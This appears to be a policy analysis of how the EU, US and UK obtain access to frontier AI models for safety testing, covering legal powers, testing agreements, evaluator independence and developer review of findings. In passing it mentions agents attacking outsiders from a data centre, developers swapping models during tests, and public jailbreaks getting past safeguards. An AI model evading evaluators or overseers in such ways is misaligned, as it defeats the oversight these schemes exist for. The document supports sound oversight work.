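The UK government's call, which closed on February 28, sought information and did not offer to buy anything. It asked for unclassified responses of up to five pages on the cost, performance and readiness of each technology, which the government planned to use to shape near-term technical pilots. The government wants Britain to be a trusted place to develop and deploy frontier AI, but the call does not commit AISI to holding developers' weights. Better protection would make a developer more willing to send its weights, but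 whoever runs the tests would still need to control the agent's network connection, because an agent can attack outsiders even from a data centre where the weights are secure.

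## Agreements and laws that decide which arrangement is used

A government can choose how to test a model only if the developer cannot refuse. A developer that gives access voluntarily can offer an API account, keep its weights and withdraw if it dislikes the terms. A regulator with legal power can specify the access it wants and punish a refusal. The European Union has had that power over frontier models since August 2026. American and British testers rely on agreements, although the US government has other ways to put pressure on developers.

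| | European Union | US: CAISI agreements | US: Executive Order 14409 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Article 92 of the AI Act | Agreements with individual developers | Presidential order and an unpublished framework | Cooperation and non-binding memoranda |
| Who settles the type of access | The Commission, if its request is proportionate | Both sides | Both sides, on terms outsiders cannot read | Both sides |
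| Testing before release | Legally uncertain | Yes | Yes, for up to 30 days | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Penalty for refusing | A fine | None known | None in the order | None |

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two reasons the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model. The first is to check whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, if the documents it has supplied are not enough to tell. The second is to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

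The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If officials still want to test the model themselves, the Commission sends a request that gives its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to provide access.

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. Under Article 2 of the regulation, each decision has to name the means of access, the components, the conditions and the time limit. The access may include:

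- APIs
- internal access, up to and beyond what the developer's employees have
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model.

This covers everything from black-box to white-box access. The last item would let officials read and alter activations, for example.

The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume, which addresses the rate limits that slow down testers who use an API. The hacking runs in the earlier example would take nearly two weeks at a million tokens a minute, but about a day and a half if the Commission required ten million.

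Developers may not impose restrictions that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Presumably, a developer could not leave its filters on if officials wanted to measure what the model can do without them.

The Commission may require the developer to disable logging of its access, but only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. A decision could therefore stop the developer from recording prompts while letting it keep a list of connection times. Officials could also ask for access to the hosting infrastructure to check that the developer had obeyed. An evaluator working by agreement can check this only if the developer allows it.

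Neither Article 92 nor the regulation lets officials enter a developer's offices unannounced, a power the Commission has in competition cases. A decision that specified internal access could still lead to an on-site evaluation if the developer had no other practical way to provide that access.

### Whether the power covers unreleased models

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has to wait until release to test a model, when a warning is less useful.

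The regulation offers some support for the opposite view, that the Commission can examine a model before release. In urgent cases, Article 5 lets the Commission order interim measures against a developer, including preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission needs only initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This power would be of limited use if the Commission could never examine an unreleased model. But it could also apply to a model already on sale elsewhere and about to reach Europe, so it does not settle the question.

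The dispute may matter less in practice for updates to a model already sold in Europe, because the Commission can ask for access to the current version and learn a good deal about the next one. It would learn much less if the next model could do something new.

### Does access to the weights include a copy?

The regulation lists "access to model weights" but doesn't mention copying or transferring them. The phrase could mean that officials run their own code on weights that stay on the developer's servers, or that the developer has to send the weights to the officials.

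There are reasonable arguments for the broader reading. Article 2 lists weights separately from internal access, hosting infrastructure and the ability to change the system's state. If officials already have those other kinds of access on the developer's machines, access to the weights adds little unless it means having the file. The list of access types is also open-ended. Article 14 sets out how developers must send information to the Commission, digitally or, in exceptional cases, by hand, so the drafters clearly expected some confidential material to leave the developer's premises.

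The narrower reading seems stronger. An implementing regulation fills in the details of a law and cannot create a new power, and Article 92 refers to access "through" technical means, which more naturally describes using a model than taking it away. The access must also be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The comparison with employees gives the Commission little support, because most employees probably have no access to the weights.

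Article 78 of the AI Act also restricts authorities to data that is strictly necessary for their work and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. Deep testing does not require removing the weights, so the Commission would usually struggle to show that it needed a copy.

It might succeed in unusual cases. If the AI Office had evidence that a developer was substituting a different model during tests, or if the developer refused to let officials run their own code, a copy might be the only way to get a reliable result. The developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would have to decide what the phrase means.

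Even if the Commission won that case, it would still need secure machines large enough for the model to run the test, and the US government might stop an American developer from exporting the weights.

### The outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Under Article 4 of the regulation, it can publish a call for applicants, choose from a standing list without a further selection procedure, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work under the EU's procurement rules. Choosing from a standing list would save time.

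Article 3 requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer, and whether the Commission has appointed that expert before. It must also consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert makes a declaration of interests and must remain independent throughout the appointment.

A recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify anyone, so the Commission must decide how much past work for a developer is too much. But a stricter rule would probably exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since developers are the main source of such work.

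Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has security protocols or can use someone else's. The expert must maintain suitable protocols until the appointment ends and keep what they see confidential. The regulation does not set a technical standard, such as one of RAND's security levels, so "suitable" could mean quite different things for an expert who reads transcripts and one who holds model weights.

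A developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria, if the expert's security lapses, or if a change in circumstances puts their independence in serious doubt.

### Fines, and whether anyone has faced one

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to the model is one of the grounds for a fine, but the Commission must first let the developer respond to its preliminary findings.

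The Commission has five years to impose a fine. A request for access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, so a developer cannot avoid a fine by prolonging a dispute over access. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, which could be a greater threat than the fine to a developer with many European customers. Both are much less of a threat to a developer that does not sell the model in Europe.

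The Commission is not publicly known to have used Article 92 to demand access to a model. The power is only a few months old, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish its access decisions. The Commission could also get much of what it wants through a structured dialogue, because a developer that knows a formal demand may follow has a reason to offer access first.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

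Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

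In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says these build on earlier partnerships, which the two sides had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding.

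The agreements cover joint research as well as tests. According to NIST, the drafters made them flexible enough to allow a quick response to advances in AI. This makes it easier to move from query access to a classified test without negotiating a new agreement. It may also mean that the developer has promised little about any particular test.

A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions and gives neither side much to enforce in court. Developers have evidently cooperated anyway, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since the first agreements. That count does not measure how often developers refused a request or offered less access than CAISI wanted.

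Which models the government reviews depends on whether it can persuade developers to submit them. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported in June that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Officials could appeal to Meta publicly, but no law required it to agree.

### What Executive Order 14409 changes

According to The Next Web, an earlier and much stricter draft of the June 2026 order would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for that version on May 21 because he feared it could weaken America's lead in AI.

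Section 3 of the signed order has three main parts. The first is a classified benchmarking process that the NSA director uses to decide which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the NSA can classify a model as covered even if its developer does not take part in the scheme. The agency would first need some way to test the model, such as buying access after release. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, because the criteria are secret. It adds that developers outside the United States may hesitate to submit models to an American spy agency, and that their governments may object.

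The second part is a voluntary framework for access. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, let the government use it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early. That period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the developer kept the government's access open after that, the government could have more time to test before the general release. But a developer could also offer only three days of access and still comply with the order.

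The order sets conditions on this access, such as confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk requirements, but does not explain what they involve. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, according to its text in the Federal Register. A developer that wanted to sue over a leak or misuse of its weights would need to rely on a separate contract or another law, which is a good reason to prefer query access until it has such a contract.

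Under the third part, nothing in Section 3 authorises officials to require developers to get a licence or other permission before releasing a model. This is narrower than a ban on such requirements, because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and Congress could pass a law imposing one.

### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Officials briefed companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

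Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, it may not have changed where most tests run. Companies that officials had not briefed could struggle to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

The framework does not cover open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The framework therefore offers no early access to them, even though early testing matters more for these models because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights.

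On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the criteria for granting access. It did not ask for the secret benchmark or the threshold for covered models. The group sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the framework is unclassified and that the government has not identified a law that authorises it.

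The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret in early November.

This secrecy is hard to justify in full. The government has good reason to hide test questions and perhaps the threshold, since a developer could otherwise adjust a model to fall just below it. But publishing whether weights may leave a developer's premises, or how soon officials must delete them, would reveal nothing about the questions and would help companies decide whether to take part.

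### How voluntary is the American scheme?

The Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order. Protect Democracy alleges that the suspension came within 90 minutes, and that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only for "trusted partners" that government agencies had chosen. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

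The directive restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to submit them for testing. Still, a developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's products in an afternoon has a strong reason to cooperate when officials ask for early access. Ropes & Gray also warns that a voluntary scheme can become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet, especially once competitors have joined.

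This kind of pressure can get a government more access than the written terms provide, but it is a poor substitute for a legal power because it has no published limits and leaves developers unsure what they may refuse. Under the EU's rules, the Commission has to give its reasons, and developers can contest them in court.

The government can also obtain models as a customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum directing agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum also provides for joint testing and research to improve the security of data centres and AI technology. A purchase contract could put a model on government-approved machines without a testing agreement, although the contract might limit what officials could do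 with the model.

These agreements and laws do not guarantee complete coverage. Defense One reported in August that the NSA was in extensive discussions with leading developers, but the agency's deputy director did not say which had joined. The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

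### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go much further than the executive order. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to provide material on request, which could include the system's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training.

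Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

The bill comes closer than the EU's regulation to requiring a copy of the weights. A duty to provide weights to a government department most naturally means handing over the file, whereas "access" can mean using the weights where they are. Choosing the Department of Energy also makes a transfer more practical, because its laboratories include Los Alamos, which has already run OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. But the bill would not require officials to take the weights in every case, and they could still choose query access when a test needed nothing more.

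The Congressional Research Service discusses two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. It mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it relies on independent auditors, so it would do little to help a government test for weapons or hacking risks. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is more relevant because it covers security testing of frontier models, as well as transparency and assessment. However, requiring security tests does not by itself entitle officials to a model's weights.

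| Proposal | Main concern | Who would test | Weights and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Severe risks from advanced systems | Department of Energy | Developers would provide them on request |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Discrimination | Developers and independent auditors | No general duty to give them to the government |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (draft) | Frontier transparency and security | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

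When the Congressional Research Service published its analysis in July 2026, no federal law required frontier models to be tested by the government before release. The Service presented voluntary cooperation and mandatory tests as options for Congress to consider.

### Britain's lack of a legal power

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand access to models. Its work grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to cooperate with governments on testing. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding.

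When Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, Britain therefore had no legal means of challenging the decision.

More money would not let the American centre compel developers to hand over their models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. UK AISI can therefore afford more staff and more tests, but developers can refuse to give it models too.

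The UK government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority and require businesses that develop or use AI to let accredited third parties audit their systems. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government support, and it would not specifically entitle UK AISI to an unreleased model or its weights.

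A British law modelled on Article 92 would be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Against a developer based in California, Britain could mainly threaten to fine its local business or restrict its sales. Some developers might respond by releasing models later in Britain, or by offering UK AISI only what the law required. UK AISI could then lose the companies' help with prototypes and filter scores, which has gone well beyond basic access.

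The American framework could also affect when Britain gets a model. If a developer gives the US government access up to 30 days before any trusted partner, UK AISI may have to wait unless the terms make an exception. Axios reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. Even if a British law required a developer to provide access, it could not make the US government permit that access.

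## Independence of the evaluator from the developer and from the government

An evaluator can depend on the developer, on its own government, or on a foreign government that can give the developer orders. Four questions help to show where the dependence lies:

- Who chooses the tests?
- Who controls the access, including the version of the model, the filters and the rate limits?
- Who can end the access?
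- Who pays or employs the evaluator?

Developers tend to use a narrower idea of independence. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists "methodological independence" among the things outside assessors can offer. This mainly concerns who decides how the tests are done. Even if an evaluator designed every test itself, the developer could still close its account after it published an unwelcome result.

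The arrangement largely determines the answers to the first three questions.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who controls the access | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | The government | The developer | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |
| On-site evaluation | The government, within the scope both sides agreed | The developer | The developer, unless a law or contract guarantees entry |
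| Sealed environment | The government, but the developer must approve the code | Both sides | Either side by refusing to sign, or the host by switching the machine off |
| Weight transfer | The government | The developer until delivery, then the government | In practice, the government that holds the copy |

The European Commission is in a stronger position than the table suggests, because it can set the terms of access and fine a developer that refuses.

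The evaluator's independence has little to do with where testing takes place. The British government pays UK AISI's staff wherever they work, so a developer cannot threaten their salaries. But ministers control the institute's budget. Officials who need a company's goodwill, or who have shared an office with its staff for months, may still judge it too leniently.

### Access that another government can cut off

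When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it cut off evaluators who had no dispute with Anthropic. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to the president told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

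Even a developer that wants a test to go ahead and has signed an agreement to allow it will generally obey its own government first. The problem extends beyond testing. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that the American government's power to withdraw a model should change how Britain thinks about using foreign AI in critical infrastructure, though it concludes that sovereign control is a complex problem.

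### The request to let American agencies test first

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

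That aim is reasonable, since a few extra weeks could let American defenders fix weaknesses that a new model can find. But excluding UK AISI seems to add little protection, because its testers normally get an account rather than a copy of the weights, and a group of American organisations already had Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request. It released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The White House's request became public more than three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 launch, so it may not have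 been why Anthropic withheld the model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second model the company had withheld that month. Anthropic had not confirmed this when the article appeared.

OpenAI's response is less clear. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and declined to comment to Bloomberg on the request. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a British government spokesperson. If the White House had a standing policy that American testers go first, either they finished with GPT-6 Astra in time for the UK test or OpenAI did not follow the policy.

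A rule about which evaluator tests a model first can leave the second with no time to test before release. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before its planned release and American agencies take the full 30 days that the June order allows, UK AISI has five days left. It would have no time left if the developer released the model a week earlier than planned.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models. The Next Web quotes British critics who drew different lessons from Anthropic's decision. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change dismissed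 any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years, because he thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. McBride's objection is harder to answer because no British law could overrule an American order.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked them about the report.

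UK AISI has at least had OpenAI's cooperation on a newer model. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes tests on a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The paper's summary gives no test dates, so it does not establish that the institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release. There is less public evidence about the institute's access to Anthropic's models since October.

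The reversal gave UK AISI permission to test but no right to do so, and the White House could make the same request again.

### What a British copy of the weights would have protected

Holding the weights of earlier models would have helped UK AISI in June but not in September.

| Event in 2026 | Effect on UK AISI | Would a copy of Mythos 5 have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| June 12: US restricts foreign use of Mythos 5 | Presumably lost its access until the US lifted the restriction | Yes, if the copy had already arrived |
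| September 1: Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | No access before release | Only as an older model for comparison |
| September 24: White House request becomes public | New models go to US agencies first | No, because the request concerned models it did not yet have |

A copy of Mythos 5 in Britain on June 12 would have been out of date in under 12 weeks. UK AISI could still have used it to try out new tests before the next model arrived, and to repeat old tests to check whether a change in scores came from the model or from its own software. But a government needs the latest model to warn people about it.

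Even the protection in June would have depended on the US allowing it. The US could have made deletion on request a condition of the original export, or told Anthropic to demand the copy back. Britain might have refused, but it would then probably not have received another delivery.

Asking for weights could also delay UK AISI's first access to a new model. American officials would probably take longer to approve a transfer of weights than an account, because a developer can cancel an account within minutes but nobody can reliably recover weights from another country's computers.

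A developer still has influence when the government holds the weights, because it supplies every new version. Earlier in 2026, in a dispute over procurement rather than testing, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Chatham House, Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label.

An agreement between the US and UK governments to test new models at the same time would have dealt with the September problem more directly than a copy of the weights would have. The US would also benefit. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, points out that UK AISI was the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of the first Mythos model and published its evaluation within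 a week.

### When the government is the only judge

A government that holds a model's weights, writes secret tests and classifies the results depends very little on the developer. But outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are good, whether officials apply them equally to competing companies, or whether a senior official changed the conclusion.

A weakness of the American scheme for testing hacking ability is that the NSA helps write the classified benchmark and its director then decides which models cross the threshold. The Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency also help write the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October 2026 that this arrangement leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes.

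If the NSA wrongly treats a model as covered, its developer may face a delay and the government spends time on it unnecessarily. If the NSA misses a dangerous model, the developer may release the model without the protections it needs. The federation also expects the secrecy to discourage developers from volunteering, because they cannot check that officials apply the benchmark consistently.

The NSA has a further interest in the outcome. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Treating a model as covered leads to a request for up to 30 days of early access, so an agency that wants to use powerful hacking tools has a reason to set the threshold low. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but outsiders would have little chance of finding any while the threshold and results stay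 secret.

CAISI could provide a civilian check on the NSA, but it has been moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office had made the request about UK AISI. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

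In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

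A tester with the president's attention may find it easier to stop a dangerous release but harder to publish a result that embarrasses the administration. The center had already stopped issuing public reports. It is also poorly placed to resist pressure. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

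### Outside assessors for the NSA's threshold

The Federation of American Scientists proposes separating the people who measure a model from the people who decide what the measurements mean. Federally funded research and development centers, which universities and nonprofits usually run with government money, would do the measuring. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already do classified work, and their contracts restrict what they can do for anyone other than the government, so AI companies do not fund them.

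The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the same agencies would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of the centers, and the developer would give that center access directly. The center would test the model in an isolated environment, keep the full logs, and write a classified report with its methods and results. For each standard, the report would state that the model exceeded the threshold, that it fell short, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would then make the final decision.

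The government already does something similar when it buys cloud services. Accredited assessors test a provider's security and write a report, and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

This would make the NSA's decisions easier to check, because if the director overruled the technical finding, an inspector or a congressional committee could find the disagreement in writing. But the centers would be much more independent of developers than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay them and assign their work. The NSA would also still help write the benchmark, and a flawed benchmark could give misleading results even if an assessor applied it perfectly. The proposal would be stronger if the centers could criticise the benchmark and send their reports to Congress at the same time as to the NSA.

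The federation concedes that its plan would take extra time and money. As a starting point, it suggests $30–75 million for facilities, hiring and computing in the first year, and $20–50 million a year after that. The first-year figure is 3 to 7.5 times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. If the money is not available, the federation suggests a smaller one-year pilot.

The proposal describes the added time as manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. That may be optimistic, since a week spent assigning the work and setting up the model would take almost a quarter of a 30-day window. The proposal does not specify whether developers would send their weights to the centers. If they did, each center would hold another copy that someone could steal, so using one center for each model would be safer.

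### The case for secrecy

Some of the secrecy is justified. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the scheme but accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. If adversaries knew which tests were on the list, they could try exploits it doesn't cover.

Detailed results can be just as sensitive. A report of how a model broke into a certain kind of network is close to a set of instructions, at least until the network's owners fix the weakness. Foreign spies might use even a model's published overall score to decide which developer to steal from first.

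Hickok compares the scheme with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators work with some mix of published criteria, public consultation and records that courts or independent experts can later review. The comparison is useful but limited, because publishing which defences a model defeated could help an attacker, while publishing crash-test results helps car buyers without creating a similar risk.

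Those reasons do not justify complete secrecy. Hickok points out that the order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors with security clearances could read the tests and results without making them public. The NSA could also publish how many models it had assessed and how many had crossed the threshold without revealing anything about the test questions.

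An allied government can provide another check if it tests the same model with its own methods. If UK AISI found that a model could take over a well-defended network, and the NSA had judged the same model to be below its threshold, American officials would have a reason to review the NSA's finding. The NSA would not have to reveal any test items. The warning would be most useful before release, but UK AISI can provide it by then only if it gets the model early enough.

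## Developer review of government findings

A government tester usually shares its findings with the developer before making them public. The developer may then get to respond, which people call "review". The term covers four powers, only one of which lets the developer stop a report.

### Correcting, redacting, commenting and approving

| Kind of review | What the developer can do | Example | Who has the last word |
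|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Point out errors | Officials tested last month's version | The government |
| Removing sensitive detail | Ask officials to cut trade secrets or dangerous instructions | The design of a filter, or a working attack on it | Depends on the agreement |
| Commenting on conclusions | Argue that the evidence does not support a finding | A real attacker would lose their account first | The government |
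| Approving publication | Refuse to let the report appear | The company withholds its consent | The developer |

Only a right of approval lets the developer block findings outright, but a right to redact can have nearly the same effect. Suppose officials conclude that a filter is weak because it reads only a user's latest message, so an attacker can spread a dangerous request over several messages. The developer can fairly call the filter's design a trade secret. Without that detail, the report contains only the claim that the filter is weak, which readers cannot judge. An agreement can limit this problem by letting the developer propose cuts while the government decides on them, and by requiring the report to mark each cut.

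A developer can also easily present a disagreement about judgement as a factual error. Telling officials they tested the wrong version of a model corrects a fact, whereas saying they should have given the model more time disputes how they chose to measure it.

### What is known of the British and American terms

Most of the terms are secret. NIST has announced CAISI's agreements with five developers but has not published their text. The memoranda that Britain signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are public but set out broad aims. UK AISI's detailed testing arrangements and the White House framework are unpublished. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had released 132 pages of records in response to Protect Democracy's request, but that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

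Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of these developers is allowed to block a government report, and have to judge from what the developers and governments have done.

In an early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute said it wanted enough time to report back to developers before a model's release. It had not decided how much of its method to reveal to them, or how to tell them about findings that might bear on national security. It also said that its staff write and approve a draft report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make, before they start setting up the model. This should limit a developer's influence, because a developer that later wants a different emphasis has to argue against a plan made before there were any results.

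In late 2024, the British and American institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST describes this work as pre-deployment testing, but both reports appeared after the models were on sale. Any review Anthropic had of the Claude report did not keep out the unfavorable finding that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases.

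By September 2025, AISI and NIST were leaving most of the detail to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts. A company that writes the public account chooses which findings to include, so it does not need a veto. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said that its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, include outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

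The posts describe serious problems, such as the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities, but the companies had already dealt with these. They may have disputed other findings or left them unaddressed. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines how companies respond to evaluations, but it relies on public evidence, so it could not count unpublished findings.

The ChatGPT Agent case also shows the risk of letting developers approve conclusions. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers believed the vulnerabilities were unexploitable until government testers showed otherwise. If OpenAI had controlled the report before then, its engineers could have removed a serious finding in good faith.

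UK AISI published more under its own name in 2026, including its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and its account of the July incident. Anthropic published a separate analysis of that incident. OpenAI published a summary of incidents in outside cyber tests of its models, describing the testing conditions that had allowed them, including a misconfigured environment that let models reach the public internet. Large developers can evidently publicize their side without changing anyone else's report.

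### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

METR has disclosed more about its terms than either government has, at least for its work with OpenAI. Its 2025 report on GPT-5 and its later reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol all include a note on independence. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff "required review and approval" of what METR published.

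In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

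OpenAI had a veto on paper, then, and by METR's account used it only to redact. After the GPT-5 report, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the public version left out:

- details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1, 2025, six days before the model's launch.

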